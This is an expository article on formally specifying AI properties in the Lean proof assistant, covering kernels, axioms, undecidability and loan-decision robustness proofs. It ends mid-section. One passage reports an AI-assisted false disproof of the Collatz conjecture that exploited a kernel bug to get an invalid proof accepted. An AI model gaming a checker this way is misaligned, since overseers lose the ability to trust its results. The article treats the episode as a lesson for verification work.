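# Formal specification of AI system properties in proof assistants: what can and cannot be stated precisely

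## Proof assistants and what they check

Formal specification means writing down what a system must do in a language exact enough for mathematical proof. Engineers have used it for decades on processors, compilers and cryptographic software. For an AI system, it means turning a requirement such as "the program must not treat men and women differently" into a statement that is either true or false of a particular program. Somebody can then try to prove the statement, and a computer can check the proof.

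A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs, and which checks every step of every proof. A formal proof must include the steps that a proof on paper leaves for a trained reader to fill in, and Hales (2026) points out in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the number of steps makes this a job for computers. Proof assistants include Isabelle, Agda, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and it is now the most popular of them among mathematicians. Lean also has uses outside mathematics. The textbook by Avigad, de Moura and colleagues, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, also covers claims that hardware, software and network protocols do what their designers require.

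### A very small example

Here is a complete Lean file about doubling numbers.

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

def isEven (n : Nat) : Prop := n % 2 = 0

theorem double_isEven (n : Nat) : isEven (double n) := by
  unfold isEven double
  omega
```

The file opens with a definition, which attaches a meaning to a name. Here, `double` takes a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) and returns that number added to itself. The definition of `isEven` looks similar but returns a `Prop`, short for proposition, Lean's word for a statement. Given 4, it returns the statement "the remainder of 4 divided by 2 is 0", which is true. Given 5, it returns the same statement about 5, which is well formed but false. `isEven` is therefore a predicate, a formal statement about an object that is true or false of it.

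A theorem is a statement together with a proof. The statement here is `isEven (double n)`, for every natural number `n`, and the proof is the two lines after `by`. The command `unfold` replaces `isEven` and `double` with their definitions, which leaves the claim that `n + n` has remainder 0 when divided by 2. Then `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic on whole numbers, proves that claim. The result covers infinitely many numbers, which testing could not establish.

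The predicate can be defined in more than one way. *Quantifiers*, a teaching page on logic in Lean, defines evenness first by remainders and then by the rule that 0 is even and `n + 2` is even whenever `n` is. Both definitions pick out the same numbers, but someone has to prove this as a theorem before substituting one for the other in Lean.

### The three parts of a verification claim

People who say they have verified a system have written a system model, a specification and a proof, and the proof assistant checks only the proof. The system model is the mathematical object that represents the real system inside the proof assistant, which is `double` in the small example. The specification is the predicate or set of predicates that the system has to satisfy, which is `isEven` in the example.

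The specification and the model can still be wrong. If the author had mistakenly defined `isEven` as `n % 1 = 0`, it would be true of every number and the same proof would still pass. The model can also differ from the machine it describes. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, but a single byte holds nothing above 255, and some processors offer arithmetic that stops at that limit. On such a machine, doubling 200 in a single byte gives 255, which is odd. The theorem is still correct about `double`, but `double` describes that machine poorly.

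Google DeepMind's verification of the encryption code in Signal, a private messaging app, has the same structure on a much larger scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, people and AI agents first built the system model by describing in Lean how the processor's instructions, its memory and the surrounding operating system behave. They then drafted specifications for the cryptography, and the agents wrote millions of lines of proof connecting the two. Libnanews reports in *Signal* that about 6.5 million lines of proof rest on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that a reader has to take on trust. Further assumptions stand in for the low-level cryptographic components.

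The team worked on the compiled program, which is what the processor runs. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's inner workings, distinguishes trust in a proof about a program from trust in the compiler's output for that program. Anyone who proves things about source code and then runs the compiled version is relying on the compiler as well. DeepMind avoided that but had to rely on its description of the processor. Some reliance of this kind always remains, because a chip is a physical object and a proof can only be about a description of it.

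### The kernel and the axioms

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. Every expression has a type. For example, `3 + 4` has the type "natural number". Statements are also types, and a proof of a statement is an expression that has the statement as its type. To check a theorem, the kernel computes the type of the proof expression and accepts the theorem if that type matches the statement.

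The rest of Lean can be arbitrarily complex. `omega`, for example, is a large program and may well contain mistakes, but it can only pass a proof expression to the kernel, which checks that expression from scratch. The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, therefore states that bugs in such proof-building commands do not threaten the system as a whole. The same design lets outsiders write their own kernels and use them to check other people's proofs.

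An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one object, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns newcomers that any user can add further axioms, including false ones. If an added axiom contradicts the others, every statement becomes provable.

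Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which an author can write in place of a proof. The programming tutorial Learn X in Y minutes states the unproved Collatz conjecture in a single line of Lean that ends in `sorry`. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.

Placeholders are useful while a proof is in progress but dangerous if they remain afterwards. Suppose a theorem about a bank's software relies on a smaller result in another file, and the proof of that result ends in `sorry`. Lean's editor still puts a blue double check mark next to the main theorem, because the kernel has accepted the main theorem's own proof. That acceptance may mean only that the theorem follows from something nobody has proved. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives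 a command for detecting this, `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem uses directly or through other results. A forgotten `sorry` appears in the list as `sorryAx`.

The same manual page distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, and an episode in the summer of 2026 suggests that this is sensible.

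### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a purported, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a mistake in Lean's kernel. The proof contained no `sorry` and the kernel accepted it, but it did not show that the conjecture is false.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the mistake. A data type in Lean can have a parameter that none of its contents mention. When such a type was used inside the definition of another, the kernel built an auxiliary type that omitted the unused parameter, so it never type-checked the value given for that parameter. That value could be a meaningless expression, which could then be used to derive `False`, a statement that should never have a proof. Any statement follows from `False`, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation.

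Kumar's proof had also passed a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda did examine the expression hidden in the spot that Lean's kernel skipped, but the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let expressions of that kind through. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

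On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. The release note for the corrected version, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), is dated the same day.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, was unimpressed by the idea of a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic, he wrote that he knew of no case, the Collatz affair included, in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, contains a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel for further mistakes, and nanoda caught all of the several he found. De Moura also notes that the false disproof needed two separate bugs in two programs.

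That seems a fair defence as long as the programs are independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it ported that part of the kernel's code. Lean now ships with two more checkers, con-leche and con-ron. Formal proofs show that neither accepts an invalid argument, as long as set theory is sound.

An honest author was unlikely to trigger this flaw by accident, because doing so required a program that sent a malformed definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the checks that ordinary users go through. An AI system searching hard for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find it.

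### Proofs that nobody reads

AI systems now write formal proofs at a scale that people cannot match. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work and came to 500,000 lines. According to Hales, the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026 has 13 million lines, which AI generated in 11 days.

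On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any human to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Alpöge spoke of presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

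A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) People had to read only the statement, which takes up two short lines in Mathlib. The statement is that wherever the zeta function equals zero, the real part of its input is one half, except at the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, so experts could examine the wording long before there was a proof.

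*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers put the statement in a separate file, used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, and checked the proof with several kernels. Sutherland's log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), records that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. One of the independent kernels checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

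When a computer can check proofs this easily, the main work left for people is making sure the formal statement means what was intended. This took little work for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the conjecture was. It is harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, discusses an AI-written proof of this theorem. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows with several examples that AI translations into Lean can also change the meaning of the original.

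### A program that decides on loans

For an AI system that makes decisions about people, proof assistant libraries usually contain no agreed formal statement of the property to be proved, so someone has to write one from a requirement in ordinary language.

Take a bank that uses a program to decide loan applications. To a proof assistant the program is a function, just as `double` is, except that it takes an applicant and returns a decision:

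```lean
decideLoan : Applicant → Decision
```

An `Applicant` is a record with entries for income, existing debts, the amount requested, repayment history and sex. A `Decision` is either "approve" or "refuse". The function from `Applicant` to `Decision` could be a rule that a bank employee wrote or a neural network with millions of numerical settings learned from past loans. Proving anything about the network will take far more work.

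The bank, its regulator and its customers want five things of this program:

- R1: A small change in the figures does not flip the decision.
- R2: No refusal takes effect before a review.
- R3: The decision ignores the applicant's sex.
- R4: The program approves men and women at equal rates.
- R5: The system does applicants no harm.

The five requirements need quite different mathematics, though they look similar on paper and most people would agree with all of them. R1 and R3 compare what the function returns for one applicant with what it returns for another, so the function itself supplies most of what is needed to state them. R2 is about the order of events, which `decideLoan` does not represent. R4 is about shares of a whole population of applicants, but the function takes only one applicant at a time. R5 depends on what happens to people after they get the money or go without it, and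 the function contains no information about that.

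## Stating a property, agreeing on it and proving it

People often say that a requirement like R5, that the loan system does not harm applicants, "cannot be formalised". They may mean any of four things.

- The property is inexpressible: no predicate in the chosen language picks it out. The test case is a predicate, written in the language of arithmetic, that is true of exactly the true statements of arithmetic.
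- The property is disputed: predicates exist, but people do not agree that any of them is the property. The test case is "the program treats applicants fairly".
- An input is missing: the predicate needs something that nobody can supply. The test case is R4, applied to next year's applicants.
- The property is out of reach of proof: the predicate is clear, but nobody has a proof or a procedure that settles whether it holds. The test case is "this program never enters a forbidden state".

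One requirement can have several of these problems at once, but it helps to separate them because they have different remedies. For example, a more expressive language helps when a property can't be stated, but not when people disagree about what the property should be.

### Truth, and why a stronger language can define it

Suppose an AI system outputs only statements of arithmetic, such as "7 + 5 = 12" or "there is no largest prime", and its owner wants every output to be true. The owner could try to state this requirement in the language of arithmetic itself, which has numbers, addition, multiplication, "not", "and" and "for every number".

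Arithmetic is about numbers, but anyone can give each statement a code number, and then a formula about numbers can describe statements. Write ⌜S⌝ for the code of the statement S. A truth predicate would be a formula True(x) such that, for every statement S,

True(⌜S⌝) if and only if S.

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that arithmetic contains no such formula. Suppose it did. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, takes any formula about codes and produces a statement equivalent to that formula applied to the statement's own code. Apply it to "not True(x)" and the result is a statement L such that

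L if and only if not True(⌜L⌝).

By the definition of a truth predicate, True(⌜L⌝) holds if and only if L does. So L holds if and only if it does not, which is a contradiction. This is the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") turned into a proof, and the proof works for any language rich enough to describe its own statements in this way.

A stronger language can still define truth for arithmetic by working up from small statements to large ones. An equation is true when both sides have the same value. "Not A" is true when A is not, and "A and B" is true when both are. "For every n, A(n)" is true when A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true. Arithmetic cannot express these rules in one formula, roughly because statements can nest any number of "for every" clauses while a single formula contains a fixed number. Lean can, because it allows definitions that work through a statement piece by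 piece and return a `Prop`. The paradox does not recur, because a sentence built from Lean's predicate is a sentence of Lean, not of arithmetic. Lean cannot define truth for all of its own statements, which would take an even stronger language.

So the owner of the arithmetic system can write the requirement after all, in Lean. What about a chatbot, and the requirement "this model never says anything false"? It is tempting to blame Tarski here too, but the trouble starts much earlier. A truth predicate applies to formal statements, and a chatbot produces English, so the requirement would have to look something like this:

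```lean
∀ prompt, isTrue (translate (model prompt))
```

Nobody has written `translate`. Suppose the bank's chatbot tells an applicant, "You'd have a good chance if you applied again in the spring." To translate that sentence, somebody has to decide how likely "a good chance" is, and for what size of loan. The answers depend on the rest of the conversation and on what the applicant could reasonably take the sentence to mean. AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean sometimes change its meaning, even though mathematics is easier to translate than conversation. Tarski's theorem would matter only once `translate` existed, and then mainly for outputs about the truth of other outputs.

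The requirement is easy to state when the outputs are formal from the start. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines an accurate system as one that never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. The definition can be this exact because the paper considers claims such as "this program always stops" or "no route leads from this point to that one".

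### Vague words and contested concepts

R1 requires that a "small" change in the figures not flip the decision. "Small" is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Vagueness*, 2002). A £1 difference in income is small and a £20,000 difference is not, but £400 is a borderline case. The bank can make the requirement precise by picking a number, say 1% of income. Some people would have picked 2%, but everybody can see what the theorem covers, and the bank can prove the 2% version as well.

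"Fair" cannot be treated this way. Two people can agree on every figure in the loan program's records and still disagree about whether it is fair, because they disagree about what fairness is. W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) gave such concepts their name. On his account, people use them to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can reasonably rank differently. He adds that nobody can specify in advance what will count as achieving it in new circumstances, and that each side knows others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs.

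Gallie illustrates this with an invented sport, something like skittles, with no points or referees. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each has supporters who sincerely believe its way is the right way to play. More data about the matches would not end the argument. One of his real examples is social justice, which he finds described in two rival ways, as giving people what they have earned or as sharing out what people produce together so that all who cooperate can live decently.

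Gallie also considers the objection that the teams are playing different games and quarrel only because they use one name for both. If that were true of fairness, formalisation would end the dispute by defining two predicates with different names. Gallie replies that the parties all trace their use of the word to a shared model whose authority they accept, as many political movements trace "democracy" to the French Revolution. He adds that competition between them may help to keep the original achievement alive. His reply seems right about fairness in lending in at least one respect. A proof assistant will accept both predicates, but the regulator still has to choose which one to demand, and people will care about the choice.

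The distinction between vague and contested concepts is not perfectly sharp. Gallie calls contested concepts "persistently vague", because a proper use of one today is no sure guide to its proper use tomorrow. In practice, choosing a threshold settles a borderline case but does not resolve a disagreement about values.

### Construct validity

Even if the bank settles on one understanding of a requirement, it still has to ask whether its predicate captures that understanding. Social scientists have long had terms for this problem. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. An operationalisation is the measurable thing that stands in for it, such as income. Construct validity is how well the operationalisation measures the construct.

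Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to the study of fairness in computer systems. They divide construct validity into seven aspects, each of which amounts to a question:

| Aspect | Question about the measurements |
|---|---|
| Face | Do they look plausible? |
| Content | Do they cover everything relevant in the construct, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Do they agree with measures already known to be good? |
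| Discriminant | Do they pick up some other construct by accident? |
| Predictive | Do they predict the things they ought to predict? |
| Hypothesis | Do they support what researchers already believe about the construct? |
| Consequential | What happens to people when somebody acts on them? |

In one of their examples, Britain's Universal Credit benefits system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a rolling one-month period. Someone who received a £1,000 monthly salary on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. A bank could easily make the same mistake. If the `income` entry in an `Applicant` record came from a calculation like that, the proof of R1 would still go through, but it would be about a number that is not the applicant's monthly income.

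In another of their cases, American health systems used software to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that the patients who cost the most need the most care. Black patients had received less care for the same needs, so they had cost less, and in one such system they made up only 18% of the patients chosen. A formal proof that the software ranked patients correctly by expected cost would not have helped the Black patients who needed extra care.

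Jacobs and Wallach insist that construct validity is a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it with evidence, whereas a predicate is either true or false of a program.

For contested constructs, they ask designers to state which understanding they are measuring, without requiring everyone to agree on it first. They argue that the best-known disputes over fairness formulas are really about values, but are conducted in mathematics that most of the affected people cannot follow. A bank could easily make its understanding of fairness explicit by calling its predicate `equalApprovalRates` instead of `fair`.

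### Inputs that nobody has

R4, equal approval rates for men and women, is a clear statement, even if people disagree about whether it captures fairness. Whether it is true depends on who applies as well as on the program. Suppose the program approves everyone who earns at least £30,000. Last year 100 men and 100 women applied, and 60 of each earned that much, so the rates were equal. This year the bank advertises at a nursing college and another 100 women apply, of whom 10 earn enough. The program has not changed, but the approval rate for women falls to 70 out of 200, or 35%, while the rate for men stays at 60%.

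The predicate for R4 therefore takes two arguments, the program and a population model, an assumed probability distribution over the people who will apply. The bank has records of past applicants but cannot know the distribution of future ones. It can prove that the rates are equal if applicants resemble last year's, but must then monitor whether they do. R5 also needs a world model, a formal description of how loans and refusals affect people's lives.

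Proposals for provably safe AI sometimes take the missing input for granted. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, assume a "judge function" that receives an AI system's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. They name defining this function as the main practical difficulty. One could use a language model as the judge, but that raises the question of validity again. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models in this role.

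### A one-line predicate that no algorithm decides

For the last of the four problems, take a program that moves through a series of states, some of which its designers have labelled forbidden. The requirement that it never enters one takes a single line:

```lean
def neverForbidden (p : Program) : Prop :=
  ∀ input t, ¬ forbidden (stateAfter p input t)
```

Here `stateAfter p input t` is the state that program `p` reaches after `t` steps on a given input. The definition is precise, and it is complete once the list of forbidden states is given. But no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether `neverForbidden` holds.

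To see why, suppose there were such an algorithm. For any program P and input w, we can build a program Q that simulates P on w and enters a forbidden state if the simulation finishes. So Q avoids forbidden states exactly when P runs for ever on w. Applying the supposed algorithm to Q would therefore determine whether P stops on w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs and inputs, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

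Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof is nearly the same, except that when the simulation finishes, Q goes on to behave like some program that has the property. If a program that never outputs anything already has the property, Q instead imitates a program that lacks it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. For example, a computer can easily check whether a program has more than 100 lines. The theorem also doesn't cover the states a program passes through before it produces its output, which is why forbidden states needed a separate argument.

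If a program enters a forbidden state on some input, a tester who runs it on more and more inputs for more and more steps will eventually find the violation, but testing alone will never confirm that a program has no such input.

### From undecidability to AI safety

Several recent papers use theorems like these to argue that there are limits on verifying AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes one of the most sweeping arguments. For a system that does not change, the argument runs roughly as follows.

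1. An artificial general intelligence must be able to carry out any computation, so it belongs among programs in general and not in some simpler class.
2. Safety is a property of a program's behaviour, which some programs have and others lack.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm decides such a property for all programs.
4. Finite hardware is no escape. A verifier can check one fixed finite system by exhaustive search, but by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot from 1950 no algorithm can decide whether a statement holds in every finite system.
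5. Even for one finite system, the search can take impossibly long.
6. So no verifier can be always right, able to recognise every safe system, and fast.

Gumbau Mezquita then considers a system that rewrites itself, using a fixed rule to turn each version of the program into the next. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, then whether a program's safety status stays the same after the next rewrite is a property of behaviour to which Rice's theorem applies. He concludes that safety can be certified permanently only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

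The theorems are sound, but they imply much less about any particular system. A system that can carry out any computation is still one program. For example, a Python interpreter can run any Python program, but people can still prove that a given interpreter never writes outside its own memory. Step 4 has the same gap, because a bank wants to know about its own computers, not all possible ones.

The conclusion about self-modification is also too strong. A loan program could adjust its weights every month forever under an update rule that cannot alter the code holding back unreviewed refusals. One proof can show that R2 survives every update, even though the program's decisions keep changing. Gumbau Mezquita in effect allows for this when he notes that his theorem need not apply if designers restrict the permitted modifications, which would sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement.

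Panigrahy and Sharan make a narrower and neater argument about an AI system, A, that examines programs and reports whether they always stop.

1. A is accurate: it never makes a false claim, though it may output "don't know".
2. Some people trust A, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
3. A counts as a human-level reasoner only if it can solve every problem for which a human has a proof.
4. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs "always stops", G loops for ever. Otherwise G stops at once.
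5. If A output "always stops" for G, that would be false. Since A is accurate, it does not, and therefore G stops.
6. Anybody who trusts A can follow step 5 and so has a proof that G stops. A can never report this, so A is not a human-level reasoner.

This version assumes that A always finishes and gives the same answer every time, but the full proof drops both assumptions. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to whether a program enters "harmful" states, provided that A finishes and never enters such a state.

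The human's proof assumes that A is accurate, which is arguably an unfair advantage, since A was not given that assumption. Adding it to A does not help, because that produces a new system, for which somebody can write a new G. The argument depends most on step 3, which disqualifies A for a single failure on a program written to defeat it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A verifier that output "don't know" for G and checked everything the bank runs would be very good.

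In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also reason from Turing's theorem, together with Gödel's result that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. They infer that perfect alignment is unattainable, and recommend cultivating many AI agents with different goals so that none dominates. They also had language models debate ten ethical topics and measured how readily the models changed their stated opinions. The results may be useful, but they are not evidence about undecidability.

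### One program, designed for proof

The standard reply to all these arguments is that a theorem about every program does not prevent a proof about one program, especially one that somebody designed with the proof in mind. Suppose a function `step`, which might be an enormous neural network, takes the system from each state to the next. Nobody may be able to prove anything interesting about `step`. But its designers can wrap it in a guard:

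```lean
def guarded (s : State) : State :=
  if forbidden (step s) then s else step s
```

If the next state would be forbidden, the system stays where it is. A system that starts in a permitted state and moves only by `guarded` therefore never enters a forbidden one. The proof takes a few lines of induction and doesn't depend on how `step` is defined. However, the system may get stuck, and the designers must be able to write `forbidden` as a test that a computer can run on a state. This is easy for "sent a refusal without a review", but there is no realistic way to do it for "harmed somebody".

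Melo and colleagues argue generally for building AI systems this way. They accept that no algorithm can check arbitrary AI systems, and propose starting from components with proofs and combining them only in ways that preserve what the proofs guarantee. Their version of the guard replaces any output that the judge function rejects with a fixed output that it accepts.

This works only if the system finishes computing its output, so Melo and colleagues also require that it always halts. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. An AI agent that calls a network in a loop until some goal is met may not halt, so they suggest a counter that forces it into a final state.

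Even when a program always halts, its other properties can be undecidable. Suppose a program reads a number n, simulates another program for n steps, and outputs "bad" if the simulation has finished by then. It always halts, but finding out whether it ever outputs "bad" means solving the halting problem for the simulated program. The inputs must also be limited in size, as they are for a loan program that reads fixed-length records. Then somebody could in principle check every case. But a record of just 200 bits already allows about 10⁶⁰ cases, so proofs about real networks have to use the network's structure instead of checking every case.

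A designed system can also come with a guarantee that covers only some of its inputs. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents a set of certificates for systems built around language models, with Lean proofs that contain no `sorry`. One certificate concerns how much editing a text changes its numerical representation. The theorem behind it is true for all inputs, but it gives a guarantee only when its premise holds. In tests, the premise held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries.

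## Properties of a trained model's outputs

R1 is the property that a small change in the figures does not flip the decision. It concerns only what the program returns. Stating it requires the function `decideLoan`, a measure of how far apart two applicants are, and a number ε (epsilon) for how much change counts as small. This property is called robustness, and much of the work on verifying neural networks is about it, but the most obvious way to write it down is wrong.

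### A definition that only constant programs satisfy

LeanVerifier is an open-source project for proving properties of machine learning models in Lean. In March 2025 it defined robustness more or less like this:

```lean
def robustEverywhere (f : Input → Class) (ε : ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ x y, dist x y < ε → f x = f y
```

The definition requires that any two inputs closer together than ε get the same class. Alex Meiburg pointed out in *Lean Verifier ie Formal verification of ML Models* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, that this forces the classifier to give every input the same class.

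The predicate requires any two inputs closer than ε to get the same class. Suppose the input is income on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.3. The inputs 0 and 0.25 are closer than 0.3, so they get the same class. So do 0.25 and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, and 0.75 and 1. Therefore 0 and 1 get the same class, although they are much further apart than ε. The same argument works for any two lists of real numbers of the same length, because the straight line between them can be divided into steps shorter than ε. A loan program that satisfies the predicate therefore either approves everybody or refuses everybody.

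The Lean definition is a fair translation of R1, so the flaw is in R1. It is the paradox of the heap. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. Any program that approves some applicants and refuses others has a boundary, and two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of it. Choosing an exact ε defines "small" but does not remove the boundary.

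Meiburg was more puzzled still to find that the project contained a proof that some model was robust. The proof relied on two added axioms. One stated that the model's score was Lipschitz, meaning that there is a constant L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most L × d. The other stated that the score was always at least 0.1 or at most −0.1. A Lipschitz function is continuous, and a continuous function cannot get from −0.1 to 0.1 without passing through the values in between. So the axioms already implied a constant classifier, and the proof was correct. If the model did in fact give both answers, at least one of the axioms was false. Lean's `#print axioms` command would have listed them both, but a reader would still have had to notice what they implied together. (A commenter in *Show HN* (2025), the project's launch thread on Hacker News, had a similar complaint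 about its fairness theorem, which covered a classifier that always answers yes.)

### Robustness at one input

The usual repair is to fix one of the two inputs:

```lean
def robustAt (f : Input → Class) (ε : ℝ) (x : Input) : Prop :=
  ∀ y, dist x y ≤ ε → f y = f x
```

This definition describes local robustness, whereas the earlier one was global. It takes a particular applicant `x` as an argument, so it can be true of one applicant and false of another. The earlier argument that moved in steps from 0 to 1 no longer works, because every comparison is with `x`. If the program is robust at 0, then 0.25 gets the same class as 0, but 0.5 may get a different one.

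Local robustness is easy to prove for an affine classifier, which multiplies each figure by a weight, adds the results and a fixed offset, and approves the applicant if the total score is above zero. If each figure may change by at most ε, a figure with weight w can move the score by at most ε × |w|, and all the figures together can move it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the score is further from zero than that, the decision cannot change.

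For example, suppose the program looks only at income and debt, on some common scale, with weights 2 and −1 and no offset. An applicant with figures (1, 0.5) has a score of 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The absolute weights add up to 3. If ε is 0.4, the score can move by at most 1.2, so the approval is certain to stand. If ε is 0.6, the score could move by 1.8, and the guarantee fails. It fails for good reason, since lowering the income by 0.6 and raising the debt by 0.6 gives (0.4, 1.1), with a score of −0.3. The proof for approved applicants is short in Lean:

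```lean
theorem approval_stands (x₁ x₂ y₁ y₂ ε : ℚ)
    (h₁ : |y₁ - x₁| ≤ ε) (h₂ : |y₂ - x₂| ≤ ε)
    (margin : 2 * x₁ - x₂ > 3 * ε) :
    2 * y₁ - y₂ > 0 := by
  rw [abs_le] at h₁ h₂
  linarith [h₁.1, h₁.2, h₂.1, h₂.2]
```

The premises `h₁` and `h₂` state that neither figure changes by more than ε, and `margin` is the test on the score. The proof turns each absolute value into two inequalities, and `linarith`, an automatic procedure for linear inequalities, combines them.

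The result depends on the choice of distance as well as on ε. The example lets every figure change by up to ε at once. LeanVerifier's original definition used straight-line distance instead, which puts (0.4, 1.1) about 0.85 away from (1, 0.5). Under that definition, the score can change by at most ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. That square root is about 2.24 here, so at ε = 0.6 the score can change by at most about 1.34, and the same applicant now passes.

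A useful global statement is also possible if the program leaves some room around its decision boundary. In the example, changes of up to 0.4 per figure never move anyone's score by more than 1.2. The bank could therefore approve scores above 0.6, refuse scores below −0.6 and refer everyone else to an employee. Then no two applicants whose figures each differ by at most 0.4 would get opposite decisions. A series of such small changes could still lead from an approved applicant to a refused one, but at least one applicant in between would be referred to an employee.

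LeanVerifier has since cut its supported claims to one, the affine result above. It covers two-class classifiers with rational weights and allows each input value to change by up to ε. The README now describes the project as a research preview. The project has moved everything else, including neural networks, into an unsupported archive, and it includes a script that audits the axioms. The *leanverifier* page on Reservoir, the Lean package registry, still advertises a framework for proving robustness, fairness and interpretability. The remaining claim is much less impressive, but it holds for nontrivial classifiers.

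### Bounds for a neural network

A neural network alternates affine steps with simple non-linear ones, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network ends with a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. Calculating exactly how far these scores can move usually takes too much computation for a large network, so verifiers compute bounds on them instead.

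The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each later quantity in turn. If the lowest possible score for the chosen class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the decision cannot change within those input ranges. TorchLean's *Verification*, a chapter in the guide to a Lean library for neural networks, gives tiny examples. Suppose the input x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the two scores are 2x and x + 0.4. Then the first score is at least 1.8 and the second is at most 1.5, so the first class is always chosen.

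The method does not record how quantities depend on each other. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and two classes have scores x and x − 0.1. The first score is always higher by exactly 0.1. But the method computes a separate range for each score, 0 to 1 and −0.1 to 0.9, and these ranges allow the first score to be 0 while the second is 0.9. The CROWN family of methods avoids this by bounding each quantity between two linear functions of the input. The x terms then cancel when the scores are subtracted, which gives the margin of 0.1.

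ReLU bends at zero, so no single straight line describes it. If its input lies between −1 and 2, CROWN bounds the output from above by the line that rises from 0 at −1 to 2 at 2, and from below by a line such as y = 0. The gap between these lines makes the bounds less precise, and it can grow from layer to layer. A verifier can close the gap by splitting the region into a part where the ReLU's input is negative and a part where it is positive, because ReLU is exactly linear on each. However, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and a network can have thousands.

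These methods never certify a decision that could flip, provided that they are implemented correctly and the arithmetic is exact. If they fail to certify a decision, a nearby applicant may get a different one, or the bounds may only have been too loose to prove that none does.

### One definition to run and to reason about

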